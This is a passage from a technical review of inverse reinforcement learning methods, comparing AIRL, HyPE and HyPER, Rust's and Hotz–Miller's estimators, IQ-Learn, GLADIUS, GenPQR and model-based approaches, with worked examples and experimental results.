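4. If all states are linked, V − h is the same everywhere, so g can differ from r only by a constant.

### AIRL's transfer experiments

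Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward, and planning with it under new transition probabilities gave optimal behavior. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random.

The next test was a maze in which the agent had to pass to the left of a wall during training and to the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the agent to repeat its old path, which the wall now blocked.

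In the hardest test, a four-legged ant was trained to run, and then two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward learned to turn and crawl on the other two legs, scoring 130. The policy that GAIL had learned for the original body scored −59, and an adversarial version of guided cost learning that classifies whole trajectories scored about −44. Training on the true reward gave 316, more than twice the score from the AIRL reward.

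Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards can hurt imitation in the original environment. With 50 demonstrations on HalfCheetah, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,840, about the same as the expert's 1,811, while the state-only version scored 892. Part of the drop may come from the benchmark's penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward cannot express directly. The restriction had little effect on the other three tasks.

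The cost function that guided cost learning produced for pouring was a poor guide for a new controller, and AIRL has a milder form of the same problem. Fu and colleagues explain that the reward tends to "forget" how it guided earlier policies, because it only has to correct the current one. They therefore also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. DAC's replay buffer similarly mixes samples from old and new policies, but does so to reduce interaction.

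### Criticism of AIRL's conditions

In 2026, Kang examined the conditions one by one and concluded that the reward is ambiguous if any of them fails.

Deterministic dynamics are probably the most restrictive condition. In the two-road example, a trip to the town by the road and a successful trip by the short cut start and end in the same states, so AIRL's formula gives both the same f. But matching the traveller requires f to be the log-probability of the chosen road, which differs between the two. No choice of g and h can therefore work.

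Kang describes a fix by Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), who replace h(s') with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics. In the example, the difference between the roads becomes half the difference between h(town) and h(ditch). Setting that half equal to the traveller's log-odds, ln 4, gives a full difference of 2.77, the correct value of arriving. But the fix makes AIRL model-based. Kang also notes that it does not identify the reward by itself, because the actions must still lead to sufficiently different next states, as in Cao and colleagues' condition for state-only rewards.

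The linking condition can fail in simple environments. Suppose an agent on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right every turn. From a white square it can reach only black ones, so no white square is linked to a black one. A bonus for standing on white would add the same amount to every policy's return from a given starting square, so it cannot be inferred from demonstrations. The bonus would matter in a new environment where the agent could stand still. Fu and colleagues note that adding an option to stay in place is one way to satisfy the condition.

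The proof also assumes that training reaches the exact solution. Adversarial training often fails to converge, and until the learner matches the expert, f reflects the current state of the adversarial game rather than the expert's preferences. AIRL's transfer results show that the split can be useful even when training reaches the solution only approximately. But those tests were all in simulation, with goals that suit a state-only reward, such as reaching a location.

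### The search inside the inner loop

Exploration is a more fundamental reason than wasted data that adversarial methods need millions of steps. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a tree in which the agent starts at the root and chooses a branch at every step until it reaches a leaf. Each allowed reward is zero everywhere except at a single leaf, so a learner that starts from scratch gets no feedback until it happens to find that leaf. With two branches per step and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, and each additional step doubles the number. If the reward moves to another leaf in the next round, the search starts again.

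Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, on some problems, standard IRL algorithms need on the order of |A|ᴴ steps to get reasonably close to the expert's return, where |A| is the number of actions and H is the horizon (the number of steps in an episode). Imitation should be easier than reinforcement learning, because the demonstrations already show how to reach a good outcome. But the standard inner loop uses them only to choose the reward, not to guide the search for a policy.

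With a known model of the dynamics, a learner does not need to interact with the environment, but it still has to search. A planner given the whole tree still has a million leaves to check, which takes computation.

The tree is a worst case. A neural-network reward usually gives some credit to states that resemble the expert's, which can lead the learner toward the expert's states step by step. GAIL also makes only a small policy update per round instead of a complete search. Ren and colleagues argue that such methods still have to solve the exploration problem at least once. In their experiments with one such method, the reward player could repeatedly widen the gap between expert and learner during the first 100,000 steps by shifting the reward.

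### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues' remedy is to start the learner in states that the expert visited. One of their algorithms works backwards:

1. Place the learner in a state that the expert reached just before the end, try the available actions, and choose a policy for the last step.
2. Go back one step, try the actions there, and follow the policy already chosen for the rest of the episode.
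3. Continue back to the beginning.

In the 20-step tree, if the reward is at the expert's leaf, the learner tries two branches at each of 20 levels, which takes 40 short runs instead of up to a million complete ones. In general, the interaction required grows polynomially with the horizon rather than exponentially.

The disadvantage is that the learner practices from the expert's states but later has to act from its own, so an early mistake can take it to a state it has never practiced from. If the average training error per step is ε, the final loss can be as large as εH², which is also the worst case for behavior cloning.

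The backward method can still do better than behavior cloning, because its practice runs include the consequences of mistakes. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, in which the expert always stays in the middle and the goal is to avoid the bottom row. Suppose the policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. Behavior cloning copies the expert and stays in the middle on the first step, so a slip puts the agent in the bottom row for the rest of the episode. The backward method encounters these slips in its practice runs and learns to move up first, so that a slip only returns the agent to the middle.

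Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm, FILTER, starts some episodes from states the expert visited and others from the normal starting point. This eases exploration and lets the learner practice recovering from its own mistakes. FILTER was more efficient than standard IRL on simulated control tasks, but it needs a simulator that can start from any state, which rules out most training on physical robots.

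### Training on the expert's data

Another option is to put the expert's transitions in the learner's replay buffer. In the tree, the buffer then contains the whole path to the expert's leaf. If the current reward is at that leaf, Q-learning can pass its value back along the path, one state at a time, before the learner has visited the leaf.

*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) combines this idea with using the expert's next action to estimate the value of an expert state, instead of the learner's choice, which may be bad. Both changes work with any IRL method that uses an off-policy learner, and they greatly sped up learning on MuJoCo tasks. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports faster learning with expert data in the buffer. On four MuJoCo tasks, the learner reached 90% of the expert's performance after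 0.7 to 1.5 million steps.

It isn't obvious that the learner can safely neglect the rest of the tree, since a better leaf might be hidden there. Suppose the current reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at some other leaf. The standard inner loop has to find the 2. Ren and colleagues prove that finding the 1 is enough, using what they call expert-relative regret, the learner's total shortfall against the expert over the rewards that come up during training. The argument has three steps:

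1. The true reward belongs to the allowed class. The learner's average shortfall under it is therefore no larger than under the worst single reward in the class.
2. The reward player uses a no-regret algorithm, such as gradient ascent. Over many rounds, its changing choices expose almost as large an average shortfall as the best fixed reward would have.
3. If the learner keeps up with the expert on average under the rewards actually chosen, its shortfall under the true reward must therefore also be small.

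For N rounds, the bound on the shortfall under the true reward is

(expert-relative regret)/N + H × (the reward player's regret)/N.

The bound does not depend on the optimal policy for the current reward, so an inner loop only has to compete with the expert, and the demonstrations show how to do that. However, the bound covers only the learner's return in the original environment. It does not imply that any reward chosen during training is close to the true one or would transfer to other environments.

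### HyPE and HyPER

Ren and colleagues built two algorithms on this argument. One of them, HyPE, is model-free. It trains a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, on a mixture of expert and learner data, and recalculates the rewards of old transitions whenever the reward function changes. Its theoretical guarantee requires strong assumptions about the value functions and the environment, but HyPE does not need to restart from chosen states.

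HyPER is model-based. In each round, it updates the reward, runs the current policy in the real environment, and refits a dynamics model to the combined expert and learner data. It then improves the policy inside the model, starting from expert states. Rollouts in a learned model can start from any state, so HyPER gets the benefit of Swamy and colleagues' resets without needing them in the real environment.

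HyPER's guarantee includes a term for model error, 2√ε_M × H², where ε_M is the model's average error in predicting the next state. With a horizon of 100 steps, an ε_M of just 0.0001 makes this term 200. That is the largest possible difference between two returns when rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the bound is informative only for models more accurate than this, and the experiments are better evidence for the method.

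Ren and colleagues compared the algorithms on four MuJoCo walking tasks (Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker), in which the environment sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one. Every method received 64 demonstrated trajectories. The researchers also used antmaze-large, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a large maze.

| | HyPE | HyPER |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the dynamics | None | Learned from expert and learner data |
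| Where the policy improves | Real environment | Learned model, starting from expert states |
| Real steps on the walking tasks | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |
| Policy updates per real step | 1 | 20 |
| Result on antmaze-large | Worse than behavior cloning | Better than behavior cloning |

On the walking tasks, HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance faster than FILTER and the other IRL methods, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest that they beat FILTER because they learn from the expert's actions, while FILTER uses only the expert's states. HyPER needed less interaction than HyPE but more computation. It made about three million policy updates in total, compared with one million for HyPE, and also trained seven neural networks to predict the dynamics.

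The maze is more like the tree, because the reward is far away and random exploration rarely reaches it. FILTER and the other earlier interactive methods scored zero. HyPE made some progress, and it overtook behavior cloning once Ren and colleagues let it restart from expert states in the real simulator. HyPER needed about a tenth as much interaction as this version of HyPE to match behavior cloning, which it then surpassed.

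Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER when a simulator can start from any state, HyPER when a model can predict the environment well, and HyPE otherwise. They expect HyPER to be particularly useful for a robot with several tasks in the same kitchen, since one model of the dynamics could be used for all of them.

HyPER's low interaction count also depended on having plenty of demonstrations. Before the learner took its first step in the maze, Ren and colleagues trained the model on 80,000 of the dataset's 999,000 transitions. They used that many because samples of 10,000 or 25,000 left parts of the maze with almost no coverage, and the model could be wrong there. On the walking tasks, the 64 trajectories contained 64,000 transitions, 320 times as many as the 200 state-action pairs from which GAIL learned to run.

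## Recovering rewards through value functions

Adversarial methods need a learner that can act in the real environment or a model of it. Economists usually have only a fixed record of what people chose and what happened next. Many of their methods use this record to estimate the values Q(s,a), then recover a reward from them. The choices give the differences in Q between actions, such as the traveller's ln 4 = 1.39 in favor of the road. These methods must then find the level of Q in each state and split it into immediate reward and future value.

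### The same model in two fields

Dynamic discrete choice models represent the agent's hidden temporary preferences as a random shock added to the reward of each action. The shocks come from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with scale 1 and mean zero. The probability that an action has the highest value, including its shock, then equals its soft-optimal probability in maximum-entropy IRL, and the expected value of the best action is the soft value V(s).

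Kang proves that the two models give the same Q, the same policy and the same probability for every possible record of states, actions and next states. So no amount of such data can show whether the traveller randomizes or responds to moods the observer cannot see. This equivalence also means an estimation method from one field works in the other.

### Solving the model for every candidate reward

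John Rust introduced the standard economic method in 1987, in a study of when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. His nested fixed-point algorithm works as follows:

1. Propose values for the reward's parameters, such as the cost of maintenance per mile.
2. Solve the soft equations for Q by substituting each estimate back into them until it stops changing.
3. Compute how probable the manager's recorded choices are under the resulting policy, adjust the parameters to make them more probable, and go back to step 2.

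Each sweep in step 2 multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, cutting the error a thousandfold can take about 135 sweeps through all the states, and each candidate reward requires a new solution. Step 2 also requires the transition probabilities, which the analyst must know or estimate beforehand.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both follow the same gradient, the expert's feature counts minus the predicted counts. Machine-learning researchers had derived the method in a different way, about two decades after Rust.

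### Using the observed choice probabilities

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the repeated solutions. The analyst first estimates the agent's policy directly from the data, for example from how often the manager replaced an engine at each mileage. This estimate, π̂, then stands in for the agent's future behavior:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Q(s',a') − log π̂(a'|s')],

where the next action a' follows π̂. The term −log π̂ is the average private shock that comes with a chosen action, or equivalently the entropy bonus.

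Because π̂ stays fixed while the reward changes, solving this equation doesn't require searching for the best policy. Once the computer has worked out how often π̂ leads from each state-action pair to every other state, it can find the Q values for any new candidate reward with a single matrix multiplication. A later refinement, nested pseudo-likelihood, replaces π̂ with the policy implied by the fitted reward and repeats the whole procedure, usually fewer than ten times. If the first estimate of the policy is close enough, the repeated estimates converge to Rust's answer.

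Sanghvi and colleagues compared training times, in seconds:

| Problem | Maximum causal entropy IRL | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Hotz–Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Objectworld, 16 × 16 grid | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32 grid | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| Objectworld, 64 × 64 grid | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

Mountain car is a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, and Objectworld is a grid whose colored objects determine the reward. On the largest grid, the Hotz–Miller method was 103 times as fast as maximum causal entropy IRL.

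The effect on accuracy depended on the amount of data and the features. In a grid whose only features were path, obstacle and goal, maximum causal entropy IRL did well with few demonstrations, while the two faster methods did poorly and caught up only with more data. Seeing the expert avoid a few obstacles is enough to estimate a feature count that applies to every obstacle, but the faster methods need a good estimate of the policy across the states. In mountain car, where every state had its own feature, all the methods did badly until they had around 400 trajectories, and then did equally well. With a neural-network reward in Objectworld, Sanghvi and colleagues found no difference in accuracy at any amount of data. The Hotz–Miller method saves a great deal of computation, but in some problems it needs more demonstrations.

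It still needs the dynamics to work out where π̂ leads. Sanghvi and colleagues assumed known transition probabilities, except in mountain car, where they first estimated them from the expert's trajectories. Kang points out that estimating P(s'|s,a) without assuming a formula takes far more data as the number of state variables d grows, because the error falls only as N^(−c/d) for N observations, where c depends on how smooth the dynamics are. If c = 1, halving the error takes four times as much data with two variables and about a million times as much with twenty.

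### IQ-Learn

Some IRL researchers tried to do without the transition probabilities. In an early model-free example, Aristide Tossou and Christos Dimitrakakis (2013) extended probabilistic IRL to unknown dynamics and reported results competitive with those of methods that were given the dynamics.

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, reverses the usual order of calculation. Instead of proposing a reward and solving for Q, it proposes Q and reads off the reward:

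r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')|s,a], where V is the soft value computed from Q.

Any Q is automatically the soft-optimal Q for the reward that this formula gives, so there is no inner loop. As Kang sets it out, IQ-Learn picks the Q that maximizes

E[r(s,a)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] − λE[r(s,a)²/4],

where the first and third averages are over the expert's state-action pairs. The first term is the expert's average reward. The second subtracts what a soft-optimal agent would get, including its entropy bonus, and the third penalizes large rewards.

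Substituting the formula for r into the first term makes most of the V terms cancel along the expert's trajectories. The first two terms then reduce to the average of log π(a|s) over the expert's actions, which is the objective of behavior cloning. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves these two terms unchanged, so they cannot resolve the shaping ambiguity. Only the penalty determines which reward is recovered.

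In the two-road example, suppose each road and destination can have its own reward. With a very small λ, IQ-Learn fits the 80% almost exactly and chooses the rewards with the smallest average square, which are 0.19 for the road, −0.77 for the short cut, 0.09 for the town and −0.77 for the ditch. The rewards for the short cut and the ditch are the largest in magnitude because the traveller rarely encounters either, so the penalty gives them little weight. If repairs then ensure that the short cut always reaches the town, a traveller with these rewards would take the road on 72% of trips, whereas one who cares only about arriving would take it on 50%.

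### What the reward formula needs from the dynamics

Computing the reward from Q requires the average E[V(s')|s,a], even when Q is correct. For the traveller with w = 2.77, Q is 1.39 for the short cut, V is 2.77 in the town, and V is 0 in the ditch. The reward for driving the short cut should therefore be 1.39 − 0.5 × 2.77 = 0. A single recorded trip gives an estimate of −1.39 if it ended in the town and +1.39 if it ended in the ditch. The errors average out over many trips. But in a large or continuous problem, most state-action pairs occur only once, so the analyst has to pool similar pairs by regression or build a model.

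A more serious problem arises in methods that fit Q by minimizing the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the soft equation. The natural approach is to square the gap for each recorded transition and add up the squares. But the average of a square is larger than the square of an average:

E[(r + γV(s') − Q)²] = (r + γE[V(s')] − Q)² + γ²Var(V(s')).

The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error. The second is a bias that comes from using one next state in place of the average.

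For the short cut, the correct Q has no Bellman error, yet every trip adds 1.39² = 1.92 to the sum. In general the extra term is w²/4, so minimizing the sum pulls w toward zero, which would imply that the traveller hardly cares about reaching the town. More data does not help, because the variance is a property of the environment. Two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the bias, since the analyst could multiply the two gaps instead of squaring one. Researchers call this need for a second sample the double-sampling problem. A simulator can supply the second next state, but a record of past behavior usually can't. IQ-Learn's penalty also squares a quantity that contains E[V(s')], so computing it from single transitions introduces the same bias.

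If every action has a single outcome, the variance is zero and the bias disappears.

### Why Q does not transfer

Q still reflects the old dynamics. The short cut's value of 1.39 is half the value of the town because the short cut used to succeed half the time. If repairs raise p to 0.9, the value should rise to 2.49. A traveller who kept using the old Q would therefore take the road too often, as the cloned policy does. Sanghvi and colleagues raise this objection to OptV, a 2010 method that learns a value function in place of a reward.

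Recovering the reward avoids the problem only if the analyst first subtracts the discounted future value under the old dynamics from the old Q, and then solves for a new Q under the new dynamics. Subtracting the discounted average future value under the new dynamics from the old Q would give 1.39 − 0.9 × 2.77 = −1.11, which falsely penalizes the short cut.

An analyst who recovers the reward without a model of the dynamics may still need one later to work out the best policy when conditions change. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) distinguishes two cases. If a bus company subsidizes new engines, the analyst can add the subsidy to the estimated reward and run a model-free reinforcement learning algorithm on the old records. If the company buys engines that wear out more slowly, the next states in the old records are wrong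 for the new engines. The analyst then has to estimate the transition probabilities, alter them to match the new engines, and plan with the altered probabilities.

### GLADIUS

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain's method, GLADIUS, corrects the double-sampling bias without estimating the transition probabilities. It relies on an anchor action, which in the bus problem is replacing the engine at a known price.

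GLADIUS fits Q to two conditions at once. The policy implied by Q should match the recorded choices, which determines the differences in Q between actions. Q should also satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action, which determines the level of Q in each state. Neither condition contains an unknown reward.

The correction uses the fact that the variance of V(s') is the smallest mean squared error that any prediction of V(s') from s and a can achieve. GLADIUS therefore trains a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s'), and subtracts its squared error. The loss for one transition is

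−log π(a|s) + [(r + γV(s') − Q(s,a))² − γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a))²],

with the bracket included only when a is the anchor. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw some recorded transitions and move ζ(s,a) closer to V(s').
2. Draw some more and adjust Q to reduce the loss, holding ζ fixed. Repeat both steps many times.
3. Compute the reward as Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

For the short cut, ζ would settle at 1.39, the average of 2.77 and 0. Its squared error is 1.92 on every trip, which cancels the bias exactly. The reward formula also needs this average, so GLADIUS uses the same ζ there. GLADIUS therefore estimates one number for each state and action, the average future value, whereas a model of the dynamics would have to estimate a whole distribution over next states.

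The guarantees assume that the expert is soft-optimal, that the chosen function family contains the true Q, and that a technical condition holds, as it does for sufficiently wide neural networks. One part of the error in Q then falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of transitions, and another falls at best as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of training steps. The guarantees cover only the states that the expert visits.

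The correction works only if ζ pools similar state-action pairs. If every pair in the data is unique and the network is flexible enough to reproduce each V(s') exactly, the subtracted error is zero and the bias returns. Very wide networks, which the convergence theory covers, could fit the data this closely if trained for long enough. The network for Q in the bus experiments was small, with two hidden layers of ten units each.

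### Tests on the bus problem

Kang and colleagues simulated a version of Rust's problem with 20 mileage levels. Maintenance costs 1 per level, a new engine costs 5, and an engine that is kept moves up one to four levels at random. Each trajectory follows a bus for 100 periods. The table shows the average percentage error of the recovered reward:

| Trajectories | Rust's method | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavior cloning |
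|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | out of memory | 119 | 46 |

Rust's method used the true transition probabilities and the correct formula for the reward. SAmQ is an earlier value-based method that groups similar states together. IQ-Learn's error stayed above 110% no matter how much data it used, which suggests that the error came from the missing normalization rather than sampling noise.

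GLADIUS surprisingly beat Rust's method, which had much more information, largely because Kang and colleagues weighted the errors by how often each situation occurred in the data. In the run with 1,000 trajectories, 71% of the maintenance decisions were at the lowest mileage, where GLADIUS was almost exactly right. At the second level its error was about 3%, compared with 1% for Rust's method. At the tenth level, which never occurred in the data, the errors were 6% and 1%. Rust's method extrapolates better because it has the linear rise in costs built in. This matters for transfer because predicting how the manager would behave during an engine shortage requires the costs at high mileages.

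Kang and colleagues then added noise variables to the state that affected neither the reward nor the mileage. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2% with two extra variables to 11.4% with 100, when there are around 10¹³⁰ possible states. Methods that need a full table of transition probabilities cannot run on a problem of that size. The test shows that GLADIUS can learn to ignore irrelevant variables, but not how well it performs when many variables matter.

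Kang and colleagues recommend behavior cloning, which minimizes only the first part of GLADIUS's loss, for anyone who just wants to imitate the expert. Their experiments support this only weakly. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, GLADIUS reached 107% of the expert's score with one demonstration and behavior cloning reached 103%. With seven demonstrations, behavior cloning reached 106% and GLADIUS 101%. Scores typically varied by 10 to 16 points between episodes.

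### GenPQR

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* handles the bias differently, by never minimizing the Bellman error directly. Its method, GenPQR, starts from the log π reward and converts it into the one member of the feasible set that satisfies the analyst's normalization. As before, μ(a|s) stands for the normalization's weights and g(s) for the known weighted average reward in each state. The steps are:

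1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, log π̂(a|s).
2. Set Q to zero everywhere. For each recorded transition, compute the target log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a'|s') Q(s',a'), summed over next actions a'.
3. Fit a new Q to these targets by regression on s and a, recompute the targets with it, and repeat.
4. Compute the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s), summed over actions b.

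In step 3, the targets use the previous Q, which stays fixed during the regression. Randomness in the next state adds noise to the targets, but the amount of noise does not depend on the new Q, so it cannot bias the fit. Because ordinary regression estimates averages, the new Q already averages over next states, and the last step does not need to do so separately.

The weakness of this approach is that repeated regression can diverge, as in an example Kang uses for a related algorithm. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are zero. Suppose the regression can only represent functions that give state 2 twice the value of state 1, and 99% of the data come from state 1. If the first guess is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2, then with γ = 0.99 the next target is 1.98 for both. The regression mostly fits state 1 and raises its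 value to 1.94. The next round raises it to 3.77, and the estimates keep growing, even though the regression can represent the correct values of zero.

GenPQR's error bound requires the regression to be able to represent its targets at least approximately. The example violates this condition because no allowed function gives both states 1.98. The data must also cover the states that the normalization policy μ would visit and the actions it would take. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s), so an anchor action that the expert takes only 1% of the time can make it about a hundred times larger. Rare actions also make step 1 less accurate, because small errors in estimating their probabilities cause large errors in the logarithms.

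### GenPQR and DeepPQR

GenPQR generalizes DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and colleagues that requires a single anchor action. DeepPQR also estimates the policy first. It then learns the anchor's Q values using only the transitions in which the expert took the anchor, computes the other actions' Q values from the policy's log-odds, and estimates the reward with a final regression. GenPQR's regressions, by contrast, can use every transition.

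The comparison used a simulated environment with five continuous state variables and five actions. Both methods had the same estimate of the policy, from adversarial IRL. The last two columns give the mean squared error of the recovered reward:

| Trajectories of 10 steps | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

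The gap between DeepPQR's and GenPQR's errors widens as anchor actions become scarcer. When the number of actions rose to 40 with the same 2,500 trajectories, only about 800 anchor transitions remained, and DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

GenPQR worked best with the simplest way of estimating the policy, behavior cloning. In a separate test with 1,000 trajectories, its error was 0.37 with behavior cloning and 0.63 when adversarial IRL supplied the policy. The reward that adversarial IRL itself produced had an error of 2.17 and no correlation with the true reward. The test put adversarial IRL at a disadvantage, because its reward could depend only on the state, while the true reward depends on the action.

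Another experiment, with 20 actions, replaced the anchor with the normalization that takes g(s) from a second dataset of average outcomes. With 5,000 outcome trajectories, GenPQR had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 when it used the anchor. With only 100, the two normalizations did about equally well. In a field such as medicine, where patients' results are often recorded, outcome data might be easier to find than a credible anchor.

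In all these GenPQR experiments, each action had a single outcome, except when a trajectory left the allowed region and restarted at random. They therefore hardly test the averaging over next states that makes reward recovery difficult without a model. The bus experiments include chance only when the manager keeps the engine, with at most four possible outcomes. Both sets of experiments scored the recovered reward on states from the original environment, so neither measured how well an agent using it would perform under new dynamics.

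## Learning the dynamics through interaction

A learner that can act in the environment can fit a model to its own experience instead of relying on a fixed record of what follows each action. It can then test candidate rewards inside the model and return to the environment for more data. HyPER works this way and needed about a seventh as many real steps as its model-free counterpart on the walking tasks.

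### Fitting a model and using it

The simplest model of continuous dynamics is a neural network f(s,a) that predicts the next state. Training minimizes the average of ‖f(s,a) − s'‖² over the recorded transitions. This loss suits actions with a single outcome. If outcomes are random, the prediction that minimizes it is the average next state. For the short cut, that average lies halfway between the town and the ditch, where no trip ever ends. A network can instead output a probability distribution over next states, and training then maximizes the probability of the recorded outcomes.

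Methods of this kind repeat four steps:

1. Act in the real environment and store the transitions.
2. Refit the model to the stored transitions.
3. Update the reward so that it is higher on the demonstrations than on the learner's own experience.
4. Improve the learner's behavior for that reward inside the model.

Step 4 can use imagined rollouts or planning. In a rollout, the policy picks an action from a real state, the model predicts the next state, and the policy picks its next action from that prediction. The policy then trains on these imagined transitions as if they were real. In planning, the learner runs many action sequences through the model before each real action, executes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting state. This is called model predictive control. Rollouts add computation during training, while planning adds it every time the agent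 acts.

### How one-step errors grow

Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so errors build up. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 mm, and the system enlarges any existing deviation by 10% per step, as a falling pole does. After k steps the total error is (1.1ᵏ − 1)/0.1 mm, which is 9.5 mm after 7 steps and more than a meter after 50. If the system instead shrinks deviations by 10% per step, like a ball settling in a bowl, the total never exceeds 10 mm. A low one-step loss therefore doesn't indicate how far ahead a model is useful.

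Model errors also accumulate when the dynamics are random. If the model's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most ε at each step, its predicted state distribution after k steps can be wrong by up to kε. Over an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted return can therefore reach about εH²/2. HyPER's guarantee contains an H² term for the same reason.

Optimization makes a learned model's errors more harmful because it steers the learner toward states where the model wrongly predicts good outcomes. Interaction corrects these errors, since the learner visits those states and records what really happens. But in IRL the reward estimate keeps changing, so a model that is accurate in the states the learner visited under the last estimate may be inaccurate in the states it visits under the next.

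### An early system for visual demonstrations

Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, observed that model-free IRL had so far been more successful on real robots with unknown dynamics. Most model-based work had assumed a known model. The team trained a detector to reduce each camera image to four keypoints, and a network to predict how the robot's actions move those points, before IRL began. They did not update either afterwards.

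The cost was a weighted sum of the keypoints' squared distances from their goal positions. The method planned a motion by gradient descent on the actions and measured the gap between the predicted and demonstrated keypoints. It then differentiated this gap through the model and the planning steps to find the direction in which to change the weights.

The method learned costs from one video of a person placing a bottle on a shelf, and a Kuka robot arm used them to repeat the task. With weights that varied over time, the final squared distance to the goal averaged 6.1 and 3.5 for two starting positions, compared with 27.0 and 15.8 for an unweighted cost. However, the dynamics model for this task also needed data from controllers that could already roughly place the bottle. Das and colleagues did not compare their method with a model-free one.

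### A learned model inside the reward

Replacing h(s') with its expected value under a learned model fixes AIRL's trouble with random outcomes. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds a full method around this idea and allows the reward g to depend on the action too. Its model consists of seven networks that predict Gaussian distributions. The policy uses both real data and four-step rollouts from the model, and the share of model-generated data starts low and rises during training.

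Errors in the learned model now cause errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a learner estimates that the short cut succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. If only arriving matters, the traveller's choice of the road on 80% of trips then implies w = 1.39/0.4 = 3.47 rather than 2.77. An agent that plans with this reward and the same wrong model still takes the road on 80% of trips, so comparing its plans with the demonstrations won't expose the mistake. With the correct p, the same reward would predict 85%.

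Zhan and colleagues prove that every feasible reward under the true dynamics has a counterpart under the learned dynamics that differs from it by at most

γ/(1 − γ) × |S| × ε × R_max,

where ε is the model error and R_max is the largest possible reward. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, this exceeds R_max unless ε is below about 0.00001. The proof also applies ε to every state and action, although the stated assumption only bounds the average error over states in the data. And because the theorem compares two feasible sets, it does not show that the method picks the true reward from either of them.

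The experiments are more informative. Zhan and colleagues added random noise to standard MuJoCo tasks and recorded each method's best score. AIRL took 10 million steps, while DAC and the new method each took 1 million:

| Task | Demonstrated trajectories | AIRL | DAC | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper with noise | 10 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| Hopper with noise | 1,000 | 2,744 | 2,007 | 2,859 |
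| HalfCheetah with noise | 10 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| HalfCheetah with noise | 1,000 | 709 | 1,046 | 1,163 |
| Walker2d with noise | 10 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |
| Walker2d with noise | 1,000 | 3,051 | 3,531 | 3,498 |
| HalfCheetah without noise | 1,000 | 3,238 | 10,102 | 6,510 |
| Walker2d without noise | 1,000 | 3,624 | 4,655 | 4,397 |

The learned model helped most when there was noise and demonstrations were few. With 1,000 demonstrations, model-free DAC matched the model-based method on noisy Walker2d and far outperformed it on HalfCheetah without noise. Zhan and colleagues suggest that compounding model errors caused the HalfCheetah result, since their fixed settings may not have captured that task's more complicated dynamics.

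They also tested the two uses of the model separately, on noisy Hopper with 1,000 demonstrations. DAC scored 2,007. Using the model only in the reward raised the score to 2,695, and adding imagined rollouts raised it to 2,799. Most of the improvement in the final score came from using the model in the reward, while the rollouts mainly made learning faster.

All these scores are returns in the training environment, so they don't show whether the learned reward would transfer. They also don't measure how closely the learner copied the expert. On noisy Hopper, for example, the learner with 1,000 demonstrations scored almost twice as high as the expert that supplied them.

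### Planning with a reward that is still changing

Most adversarial methods train a policy and discard the reward when training ends. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced the policy with a planner that uses the current reward each time it acts. Their method, MPAIL, learns from demonstrations that contain states but no actions.

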